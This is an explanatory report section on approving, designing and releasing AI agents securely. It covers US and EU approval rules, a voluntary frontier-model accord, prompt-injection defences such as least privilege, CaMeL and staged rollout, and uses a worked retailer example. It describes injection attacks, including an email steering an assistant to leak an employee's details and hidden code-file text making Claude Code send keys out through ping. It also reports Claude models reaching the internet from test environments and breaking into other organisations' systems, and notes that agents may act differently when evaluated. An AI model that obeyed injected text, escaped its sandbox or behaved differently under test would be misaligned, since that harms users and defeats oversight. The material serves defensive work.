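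The memorandum does not replace the older authorisation. It covers only the parts of a system that rely on AI, and its definition of risk excludes the security of the data that people feed into a model. It does not cover AI in national security systems. At the benefits office, an impact assessment might examine whether the agent treats claimants fairly but miss the old code that changes bank accounts. The review for the authorisation to operate should cover that code, if the office drew the system boundary widely enough.

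### The European Union's checks

The European Union's AI Act makes the provider, usually the company that develops the system, responsible for the first check. Before selling a high-risk system or putting it into service, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity. High-risk uses include hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits.

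For most of these uses, the provider assesses its own system. An outside body takes part in the assessment of some biometric systems and of many products that already needed outside approval, such as medical devices. The provider then issues a declaration of conformity, which must give the signer's name and function, and keeps it for ten years. The signer represents the seller, and the declaration covers the product for its intended purpose wherever customers install it, whereas an American authorising official signs for one installation.

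The Act partly fills that gap. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for purposes such as judging creditworthiness, must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. The retailer's support agent would need neither check, because answering customers' emails is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Anyone planning a launch should check the dates in the Act's current text.

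### Voluntary checks on frontier models

No US official has to approve a frontier model before its developer releases it. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can consult the government on whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", give officials early access to it, and work with the government to choose trusted partners who also get early access.

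The government gets access for up to 30 days, but legal summaries differ on when that period ends. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* counts back from the release to trusted partners, while Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* counts back from the release of the model. If the partners get the model weeks before the public does, the two end dates are weeks apart. Mondaq also quotes a disclaimer that the order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

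In August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the framework was complete. The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not judge how good a check it was.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models under agreements with their developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so testers can find out what a model could do if someone got past its protections. Testing the model itself gives better evidence than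 reviewing a package of documents. But the agreements provide for shared information and voluntary improvements, and CAISI cannot refuse a release.

The second arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six companies or their representatives signed with Trump on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Each company runs internal controls, has an internal team check them, brings in an outside auditor or evaluator to test whether they work, and appoints an independent board committee to oversee the rest. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. The signatories do accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's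 *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

In early December the companies, listed as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed on dates. They will hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same day, so the auditors may spend their first month without agreed standards to audit against. The companies have no binding deadline to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*,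 so clean reports from different companies may not be comparable.

Outside auditors are still an improvement on companies that only check themselves. An auditor can report that a control failed, and the board committee must see that the company fixes it. But the accord does not require anyone to approve a particular model before release, as a formal approval system would.

Approval at release can also come too late. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed test incidents. For such models, approval "before harm is possible" would have to come before some of the testing. The accord does call for controls during training as well as deployment.

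### Whether a signature makes a system safer

Critics of formal approval argue that an official can sign off on complete paperwork even if the system is not secure. Craig Riddell of the security company Wallarm, quoted in *White House AI order draws fresh cybersecurity scrutiny* (Tarre, 2026), warned against "turning model reviews into a compliance exercise". Wallarm sells security products, but NIST itself writes that "simply identifying and capturing risk information" does not improve a system's security.

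At the benefits office, for example, the security plan might state that the agent changes bank details only for the claimant who wrote in. The assessor sees that the setting is switched on and records the control as present, but nobody tests it by emailing the agent from a stranger's address to ask for a change to someone else's account. The official then signs a package that is complete and accurate but doesn't show whether the control works.

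An empty review wastes time and can also raise a team's confidence without evidence. The retailer's team was 70% confident that its code was sound, which made an immediate launch worth $84,000. Suppose an official signs off after a review that could not have found the hole, and the team's confidence rises to 90%. The same formula now gives $268,000, although nobody has learned anything about the code.

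It is also hard to find a signer who is both independent of the project and familiar with the system. The chief information officer at CMS has some distance from any one project but signs for every system, so can't know each one well. A signer at OMB's "lowest appropriate level" may know the agent in detail but report to the person who wants it launched. An independent reviewer who writes directly to the signer helps, if the reviewer can test the system and not just read about it.

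Defenders of approval reply that without a signature, nobody is responsible for the risk. If each team answers only for its own component, each can blame another component, as Meta's lawyer did after the Instagram takeovers. An official who has signed for the whole system cannot use that defence. The official also has the authority to stop the system, which an ordinary reviewer often lacks.

The reply is right about responsibility, but it assumes that officials face consequences for the risks they accept. NIST's answers on the authorisation step explain how an official can withdraw an approval, but not what happens to an official who accepted a risk carelessly. If such officials usually face no consequences, requiring a named official to approve each system will not change much.

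Approval does most for security when the official sets conditions. Suppose the benefits office's official allows the agent to propose a new bank account but requires staff to phone the claimant, on the number already on file, before the change takes effect. A stranger's email alone then cannot redirect a payment, even if the package contained errors about the code.

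## The view that security must be settled in the design

The phone call that protects the benefits office's claimants was a condition of approval, but it changes how the system works, and the office could have chosen it before anyone wrote code. People who hold the design view think most security decisions are like this. An approver who arrives at the end can accept, refuse or attach conditions to what the team has built, and by then a refusal wastes months of work.

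Limiting harm is easiest before building starts. If the retailer decides at the outset that its support agent may open only the record of the customer who wrote in, it needs one meeting and one extra check in the code. After two months of trials, the agent's instructions, the practice cases and the sponsor's forecast may all depend on searching the whole customer list, so meeting a reviewer's request for the same limit would require a rebuild.

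David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre fears that the industry will again learn this only through breaches. Attacks that insert database commands into web forms peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults made such attacks rare only after a decade of breaches.

### An easily confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using powers they don't have themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the invented example of a company whose agent installs software updates and can write to any file. An employee outside the IT team asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The employee isn't allowed to delete those logs, but the agent is, so it deletes them.

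Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check who it is acting for. David C argues that nobody can do this reliably inside a language model, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The retailer should therefore assume that anyone who can email the agent can use every tool the agent has.

Protection then has to come from ordinary code around the model, which applies the same rule however persuasive the email was. If the model submits a $5,000 refund for a $40 order, the refund program rejects it. David C is wary of relying on filters that look for known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, he writes, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

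OpenAI, a large seller of agents, concedes much of this. It wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack email disguised as a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring. The email told the recipient's assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked half the time in a test with one particular user request. According to OpenAI, input filters usually miss such emails because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie.

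OpenAI compares an agent to a human support worker. An employer expects some customers to mislead its staff, so it uses software to limit how much each worker can refund. OpenAI also expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist such tricks better than a person would. If that happens, the case for strict limits will weaken, but a retailer launching an agent this year has to use current models.

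### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a system only the access its task needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and others, recommends treating the model the way an operating system treats untrusted programs. Separate software checks every request to read a file, run a command or send a message, and the model cannot bypass these checks.

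One gap in the list of permissions can let an attacker steal data. The programming agent Claude Code asked a person to approve many commands that could send data out, but it mistakenly allowed *ping*, which checks whether another computer responds, to run without approval. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and then ping an address that contained them. Looking up that address would send the keys to the attacker.

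The retailer's refund program should also check each refund when the agent requests it. In another of the six agencies' invented cases, a support agent checks its permissions only at start-up. After an attacker takes over a scheduling add-on, the agent keeps relying on the old permissions, which lets the attacker into account management and then into billing and refunds.

These limits need not make agents much less useful. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how many ordinary tasks agents completed under ten defences when nobody was attacking. Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls to those the user's request requires, lowered the completion rate by at most 7 percentage points. DRIFT, which also uses a model to check whether an instruction conflicts with the task, lowered it by 18 points with one model and 25 with another. Two filters that screen incoming text cut task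 completion by a quarter to a half, because they also removed harmless text that the agents needed.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rough guide to which powers to remove. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of the following:

- input from people the organisation does not trust
- access to private data or sensitive systems
- the ability to change things or communicate with the outside

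An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval. The retailer's agent has all three. The support assistant that Meta began rolling out about five months later seems to have had them too, though Meta blamed the Instagram takeovers on separate code.

### Dropping to the writer's powers

David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its permissions drop to that person's. While the support agent reads a customer's email, it can do only what that customer could do when logged in to the website. For an unknown sender, it can look up the returns policy and little else. Senders can forge an email address, so the code should rely on a login to identify the customer. The rule would also have stopped the update agent from deleting the firewall logs.

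The rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares an agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same checks but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the twin would not also reveal. Suppose a user lets an assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injected order to send the calendar reveals nothing extra, because a genuine request would have obtained it. An injected order to include a password reset code does, because the twin would never send one.

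Dongol then proves, with a computer checking every step, that one limit prevents such leaks. By the time the agent first reads untrusted text, the software around it must have permanently withdrawn every tool that an injected instruction could use. If an agent reads a stranger's email and then a secret before it loses the ability to send messages, instructions in the email can make it send the secret out.

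The proof covers agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted, and it assumes that each injected instruction triggers a single tool call. It also covers only leaks, not other harms such as a refund that the agent should not have paid. A system that refused every request would meet Dongol's definition, so a team has to measure usefulness separately. In its plainest form, the limit is a poor fit for a support agent, because an agent that can no longer send messages once it opens an email cannot answer that email.

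### Separating the plan from untrusted text

Another approach lets the agent keep its tools but stops untrusted text from choosing how it uses them. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in 2025. Suppose the retailer's support manager asks an assistant to read today's complaints and send a colleague, Priya, a list of late orders:

1. A planning model receives the manager's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the complaints, extracts the order numbers and sends Priya the list.
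2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When a step requires understanding an email, the interpreter passes the email to a second, quarantined model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with a tag recording where it came from and who may read it. The planning model never receives the contents.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the tags against a policy, such as a ban on sending customer data outside the company.

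If a complaint contains an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, that instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything. An attacker can still corrupt an answer, for instance by supplying a false order number. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that this is why Debenedetti and colleagues added the tags and policies to Willison's earlier two-model design.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the downside with teams of agents that each ran CaMeL. The first pair of figures below comes from 112 industrial maintenance tasks with no attacker, and the second from 949 attacks per model on office, banking and travel tasks.

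| Model | Tasks completed, without and with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, without and with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% → 82.1% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% → 67.0% | 1.5% → 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% → 64.3% | 36.1% → 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% → 55.4% | 24.6% → 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% → 20.5% | 2.1% → 0.0% |
| Average | 79.5% → 57.9% | 12.9% → 0.2% |

CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by only about five points here, but by 13 on the office, banking and travel tasks. It had no room to improve GPT-5.5's security in this test, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might get through. They switched off the policies in step 5, so the figures reflect only the separation of planning and reading. A strict policy could lower the score further.

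Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to commit to a plan before anyone knew what the data contained. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds it needs one, but CaMeL can only follow branches already in the program. In some maintenance tasks, one agent could not find data for the requested dates or machine and returned similar data instead, and the fixed program continued with the wrong data.

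### Simpler patterns

CaMeL suits an assistant whose instructions come from someone it can trust, but the retailer needs something else because its support agent's instructions arrive in a stranger's email. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences. The paper describes six ways to get closer to that and discusses their drawbacks without giving percentages.

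| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and gets no result back | Trigger an allowed action | Requests the developers did not foresee |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Alter the contents of a call, such as an email's text | Steps that depend on what it reads |
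| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get one document misjudged | Tasks that do not split into small questions |
| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another reads outside text and returns values the planner cannot open | Corrupt those values | Tasks that are hard to plan without seeing the data |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a whole program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt values the program uses | Steps the program did not anticipate |
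| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's words before the model writes its answer | Influence which action the model picks | Answers that respond to the customer's wording |

For a furniture shop's support chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation. The chatbot might send a customer a link to their latest order or to the password-change page, and the customer would log in and do the rest.

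### The support agent, redesigned

Suppose the retailer rebuilds its agent along these lines. The refund program caps each refund and each day's total, whatever the model requests. The agent chooses among fixed replies and no longer sends any data out. A customer who wants order details gets a link to log in. Staff answer the emails that no fixed reply fits, so the yearly savings fall from $600,000 to $540,000.

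In return, assume that expected refund fraud falls from $60,000 to $6,000 and that a leak becomes a tenth as likely. A leak is still possible because the agent still opens records, the model's supplier still receives them, and the new code may contain mistakes.

| | Code is sound (70% likely) | Code has a hole (30% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | +$540,000 | +$540,000 |
| Running cost | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
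| Expected refund fraud | −$6,000 | −$6,000 |
| Expected leak loss | −$8,000 (0.2% of $4m) | −$100,000 (2.5% of $4m) |
| Net | +$426,000 | +$334,000 |

The launch now pays whether or not the code has a hole. Its average value is $398,400, compared with $84,000 for the original agent and $220,000 for the plain web form. Testing for a hole was worth up to $168,000, but it is now worth nothing to the launch decision because no result would change it. The sponsor and the reviewer no longer need to argue about a six-week delay. The yearly chance of a leak falls from 8.9% to about 0.9%, which is under the 1% limit that the original agent would have failed even with sound code.

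The redesign also makes financial sense for a retailer that counts only its own $1 million share of a leak. This retailer had no financial reason to test the original agent, but it has one to rebuild it, because its average gain rises from $351,000 to about $425,000. Savings on mistaken refunds offset most of the lost staff time. The customers' expected loss falls by nine-tenths, even though the retailer doesn't count that loss in its decision.

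### Lost usefulness

The $60,000 loss of savings is an invented figure, and critics of the design view expect real losses to be larger. The table of CaMeL results roughly indicates the range, although maintenance tasks are very different from customers' emails. If savings fell in the same proportion as Claude Fable 5's completed tasks, the redesigned agent would save about $455,000 and still be worth $313,000 on average. If they fell as far as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's, it would save only $191,000 and lose money if the code had a hole, so the test would be worth something again.

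Older benchmarks probably understate how much defences reduce an agent's usefulness in open-ended work. On *AgentDyn* (2026), a set of tasks where the agent has to adapt as it goes, defences sharply reduced the usefulness of GPT-4o. With the best of the five defences tested, the agent completed about 80% of tasks on an older benchmark but 53.4% on this one. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), which surveys 41 defences, reports that most cannot support tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent has just read.

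Defenders of the design view can reply that a support agent doesn't need to do open-ended work. Many emails to a retailer ask where a parcel is or how to return something, and staff can handle the rest. The six agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The defenders' reply is convincing for the retailer but much less so for a programming agent, which is useful largely because it reads unfamiliar files and decides what to do next.

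Asking a person to approve risky actions recovers some usefulness, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe ones. An approval can also be too general. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves sending a reply, and an injected instruction uses up that approval to send out her private data instead. Having the user approve the exact message prevents this, although an attacker who can time the replies may still learn a little. Staff at the retailer should therefore approve each refund for a particular amount to a particular customer, and the refund program should accept nothing else.

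### Exceptions added later

A design that is safe in March may have changed by November. The head of support might ask to let the agent write its own replies over Christmas or email order details directly. Each request sounds small, but granting either one would reopen the route an attacker could use to get data out.

Connecting two safe systems can have the same effect. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent treated the database text as untrusted but pasted it into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data out. A revised version, which keeps trusted instructions and untrusted data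 in separate channels between agents, stopped every attack in their tests. It lowered task success in the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

Organisations can at least make exceptions visible. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a machine-readable list of what an agent may do, including its tools, permissions, memory and the approvals it needs. Software compares each new version of the list with the last, though somebody still has to refuse any unacceptable change. Dutta and Moharir made 33 artificial changes, such as adding a tool or removing an approval, to the lists of 13 open-source agents, and the software identified them all. The comparison covers only what the team has declared, so it would miss a permission that nobody wrote down.

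### Claims that nobody checks

"Secure by design" is easy to write in a security plan, but an official may find the claim no easier to check than any other in the file. Even careful designs contain mistakes. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a flaw that other researchers found in CaMeL's interpreter, which can label a value as trusted even when it depends on untrusted data.

Dongol offers the most rigorous answer, a proof. The method showed that some of 25 small example agents were secure and others were not, including some whose protections looked sensible. But the proofs concern simplified agents, and they apply to a real system only if it meets seven assumptions about how it runs. Few retailers will write a proof, and those that do will still have to check that their system meets the assumptions.

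Another check takes less work and follows from David C's advice to imagine an attacker with direct access to the tools. The team can take the model out and call the tools itself, for example by requesting a $5,000 refund, trying to open another customer's record and trying to send text to an outside address. Ordinary code should block these attempts every time, and it does so more dependably than a model.

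The retailer should run this check even though it no longer needs the earlier test. If the limits are written down but not enforced, fraud and leaks return to their old levels while the savings stay at $540,000. The agent then gains $300,000 if the code is sound and loses $620,000 if it has a hole. The average gain is $24,000, which is $60,000 less than the original agent's.

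## The view that systems should be released in stages

The retailer's team can check the limits in its design by calling the tools directly. But those tests can't show what customers will write in December, or whether staff will still check the agent's proposals after it has gone three weeks without a mistake. People who favour staged release argue that nobody can predict live use from a review. They would first run a system where its mistakes are small and reversible, and widen its use only as evidence comes in.

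Official advice on agents now also favours staged release. In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend "progressive deployment", in which an organisation starts an agent with restricted tools or in an isolated environment, then gives it more access and independence in steps. The organisation uses continuous evaluation to decide when to widen the agent's scope and when to take access away after a failure. The agencies do not specify the size or length of the stages or the results needed to pass them, so a team could claim to follow the advice after a one-day trial.

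Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out a similar principle in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Under "validated deployment", an organisation sets criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing an agent, based on how independently it acts, how sensitive its work is and how much it can do. Bengio and colleagues conclude that this cannot be a one-time approval. One of their examples, a scheme from Amazon Web Services, automatically reduces an agent's independence when it detects a security event.

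### Six stages for the support agent

The retailer might plan six stages for its redesigned agent. The limits below are invented, and the retailer sets them before the first stage.

| Stage | What the agent can reach | The retailer moves on when | It stops or goes back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Stored emails, no tools | Every scenario meets its pass mark | Any scenario fails |
| Sandbox | Copies of the tools, invented customers | Attack tests and simulated outages cause no forbidden action | One forbidden action gets through |
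| Shadow mode | All live emails, but replies and refunds only go into a log | Two weeks of drafts agree with staff in 95% of cases, and someone has explained the rest | A draft would have exposed a customer's data |
| Canary | 1%, then 10% of customers | 3,000 tickets pass without a serious fault | One serious fault occurs, or customers complain more than they do about staff |
| Limited users | All customers in one country | Three months pass, including a busy season | A serious fault occurs, or staff approve refunds without reading them |
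| Wider powers | Larger refunds, one change at a time | Each change has had its own clean period | Losses exceed the limit for that change |

In the offline and sandbox stages, rolling back only means fixing the agent and testing it again. From the canary stage onwards, it means returning tickets to staff, which is easy while staff still answer most of them. At 10% of traffic, a rollback adds about 385 tickets to their week. After full release, it adds about 3,850, and the retailer may no longer employ enough people to answer them.

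### Offline tests and the inconclusive result

In an offline test, the agent answers stored emails with no tools connected, so a mistake wastes only computing time. The retailer can replay last year's complaints and find those the agent misreads. It has to test the agent on each email many times, because the agent's answers vary.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a rule for judging such repeated runs. The team counts how often the agent succeeds in a scenario and calculates a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the results. The scenario passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

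Suppose the required success rate is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs, however many are made. After 50 runs, the interval for its true success rate is 79% to 96%, and after 100 runs it is 83% to 95%. Both results are inconclusive because the intervals include 85%. After 200 runs, the lower end is just above 85%, so the scenario passes.

The rule then combines the scenarios and returns one of three answers:

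- *Deploy*, if every scenario passes and the tests have covered enough of the agent's tools and behaviour.
- *Block*, if any scenario fails.
- *Manual*, meaning that a person decides, if a result is inconclusive or the coverage is too thin, as when an agent has ten tools and the tests use three.

If a test could only pass or fail an agent, the team would have to count an uncertain result as one or the other. Passing uncertain agents would reward teams for testing little, because a short test seldom produces clear evidence against a bad agent, and failing them would block good agents that nobody had tested for long enough. A person who reviews an uncertain result can order more runs, or allow a smaller launch in the meantime. *AEGIS*, a release pipeline for medical AI, goes further, with two outcomes between approval and rejection: conditional approval and review by clinicians.

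Most results can also turn out inconclusive. Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 runs per scenario in routine pipelines, with a sequential test that can stop sooner. Under the plain interval rule, an agent with 30 runs would pass an 85% threshold only if it succeeded every time, and would fail with 21 successes or fewer. An agent whose true success rate is 90% would go to a person for review more than nine times in ten. A reviewer who receives inconclusive results every week will probably start approving them out of habit.

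An 85% pass mark may be enough for ordinary usefulness, but for serious faults it needs to be nearer 99.9%. By the same rule, the retailer would need 3,838 runs without a failure to show that rate. This would cost $115 at about three cents a run, the average in Bhardwaj's experiments. It would cost at least $19,000 at the $5 to $15 a run that Bhardwaj gives for complex runs on the strongest models. In both cases, the tests would use only emails the retailer already had.

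### The sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated copy of the working environment, like the practice mailbox on which the retailer first tried its agent. It can reveal faults in how the parts of a system work together, such as a refund tool that times out and then pays twice. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, advise running complete tasks in a close copy of the real environment and checking which records the agent changed and which outside services it called, as well as its final answer.

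Testers should also attack the system at this stage, but Huo and colleagues cite a finding that only 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover qualities such as security, speed and resilience. A useful test is to write from a stranger's address and ask for a code to reset someone else's password, a request that worked on Meta's assistant. Testers will still miss attacks they don't think of. The six agencies add that an agent may behave differently during an evaluation, so a clean result in the sandbox may not mean the agent is safe in live use.

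### Shadow mode and the hospitals' silent trials

In shadow mode the agent works on live emails while staff answer customers as before. Hospitals call the same method a silent trial. *Artificial intelligence in context* describes it as connecting an AI system to the systems it will use in practice without letting it affect patient care. Besides measuring accuracy, staff can check data security, choose alert thresholds and find out whether the tool fits their work.

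Duke University's health system in North Carolina has published its process. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how the Duke Institute for Health Innovation takes a predictive model from idea to silent trial:

1. Clinical experts help choose the outcomes to measure before anyone builds the model, and the team sets targets relative to current practice.
2. The team trains the model on past patients and tests it on others. Where possible, these include patients from a later period and from Duke's community hospitals.
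3. It measures accuracy, the number of alerts per shift, the time staff need to evaluate each alert, and the cost of false alarms and missed cases.
4. If the model passes, the team connects it to the live patient record system in "silent mode" and tests it on data as they arrive.

A separate group at Duke reviews, approves and manages such models. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes the group's process as having four phases with checkpoints, and silent evaluation is one phase. The form for one checkpoint, in Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024), calls for a recommendation with reasons, an overall assessment of risk and benefit, a fact sheet that users can open, and a record of changes to the model's inputs, thresholds or purpose that might alter its regulatory position. Somebody therefore still has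 to make and justify a decision based on the evidence from silent evaluation.

The Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto ran a silent trial of a model that uses an ultrasound image to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. The model's score is the probability that it ranks an obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. *The silent trial* reports that the score fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on new patients. The mix of patients' ages, affected sides and image formats had changed. After the team corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

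A hospital that had relied on the 0.90 score would have given its surgeons predictions no better than chance. The corrected scores have a weakness too, because the researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery, and the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. Melissa McCradden, who worked at SickKids, calls the silent trial the "algorithm graveyard" in the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI*. She and her colleagues want such trials to become mandatory in medicine, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that silent trials vary widely and that there is no formal guidance on how to run one.

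Running a system silently, with its outputs hidden from users, cannot show how people will respond to it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British study of AI that reads chest X-rays, in which radiologists could not see the outputs. This removed the risk that they would defer to the AI, but it also meant the trial could not measure whether they would. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* therefore recommends following the silent phase with a pilot that records why clinicians override the model, then a study that compares patients' results with those of a comparison group. It also recommends suspending a system whenever required data are missing or performance falls outside preset limits.

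The support agent has the same gap. When a conversation runs to several emails, the customer's second email answers what a member of staff wrote, so the log shows only what the agent's first reply would have been. Shadow mode also carries some risk, because hostile emails reach the agent and it opens real records. The retailer therefore has to disconnect every way of sending data out.

### How many tickets a canary needs

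In a canary release, the agent handles a small share of real traffic, and the operator compares its results with those of staff in the same weeks. This is the first stage in which customers react to the agent's own replies. Using the same weeks matters because complaints rise every December, regardless of who answers the emails.

Suppose the retailer handles 200,000 tickets a year, and the agent makes a particular mistake in 1 of every 1,000. The chance of at least one such mistake in *n* tickets is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

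| Share of traffic | Duration | Tickets | Chance that the fault appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | One week | 38 | 4% |
| 1% | Four weeks | 154 | 14% |
| 10% | One week | 385 | 32% |
| 10% | Four weeks | 1,540 | 79% |
| 100% | One week | 3,850 | 98% |

Seeing no fault in a week at 1% is therefore almost no evidence that none exists, although a sponsor could easily present it as a successful trial. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault, the retailer needs about 3,000 tickets, which takes 78 weeks at 1% but less than 8 weeks at 10%. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London silently ran a model that predicts the length of children's stays for six months and 1,052 admissions, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. That run would have had a 65% chance of encountering a fault as rare as the retailer's.

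Shadow mode is quicker than a canary because it can use all the traffic at once. Two weeks of it would almost certainly include the fault, without harming anyone. The canary is for faults that appear only when customers and staff respond to the system's output.

These chances apply only if staff notice the fault when it occurs. If they read only half the agent's replies, the chance of catching it in four weeks at the 10% stage falls from 79% to 54%. They can read every reply at that stage, since 385 tickets a week is 77 per working day.

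A trial can also miss a rare fault. After 1,540 tickets without the fault, the retailer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 500, which at full scale could still mean 400 bad tickets a year. The retailer may accept that if each one is a mistaken $30 refund, since the total loss would be $12,000. But if each one sends a customer's address to a stranger, the retailer needs a longer trial or a design in which the agent cannot send addresses at all.

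### Limited users, wider powers and Waymo

In the limited-users stage, the agent handles all the tickets of a chosen group for months. This can reveal problems that take time to appear, such as customers learning which complaint always gets a refund, or staff approving refunds without reading them. The retailer can then expand the agent's powers one at a time. If it raised the refund limit and extended the agent to a second country in the same week, it could not tell which change caused a jump in losses.

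Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has a more developed version of this process. The company repeats its review before major changes such as safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) had already described readiness as "not a one-time event". *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria behind each decision. They include how the software handles situations likely to cause serious injury, and whether the team has dealt with known bugs, each rated by its worst plausible harm. A risk that stays above "very low" after fixes becomes an "escalated issue" with a deadline.

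Each method of assessment has a staff owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A safety board approves the targets before the evaluation and the release after it. Favaro and colleagues describe the final judgement as qualitative, with no criterion ranking above the others, though a single event has blocked an entire deployment.

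The board's approval also covers how the release will happen, and it can set four limits:

- the conditions in which the cars may drive, for example whether they may operate in denser fog
- the speed of the rollout across the fleet and in each city
- the total number of miles the fleet may drive
- the division of those miles between cities, since a city with heavier rain may carry more uncertainty

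The cap on miles limits harm even when nobody knows the exact rate of accidents. Suppose engineers believe that a certain kind of crash happens at most once in a million miles. A cap of 500,000 miles keeps the expected number of these crashes at or below 0.5. The retailer could cap tickets in the same way.

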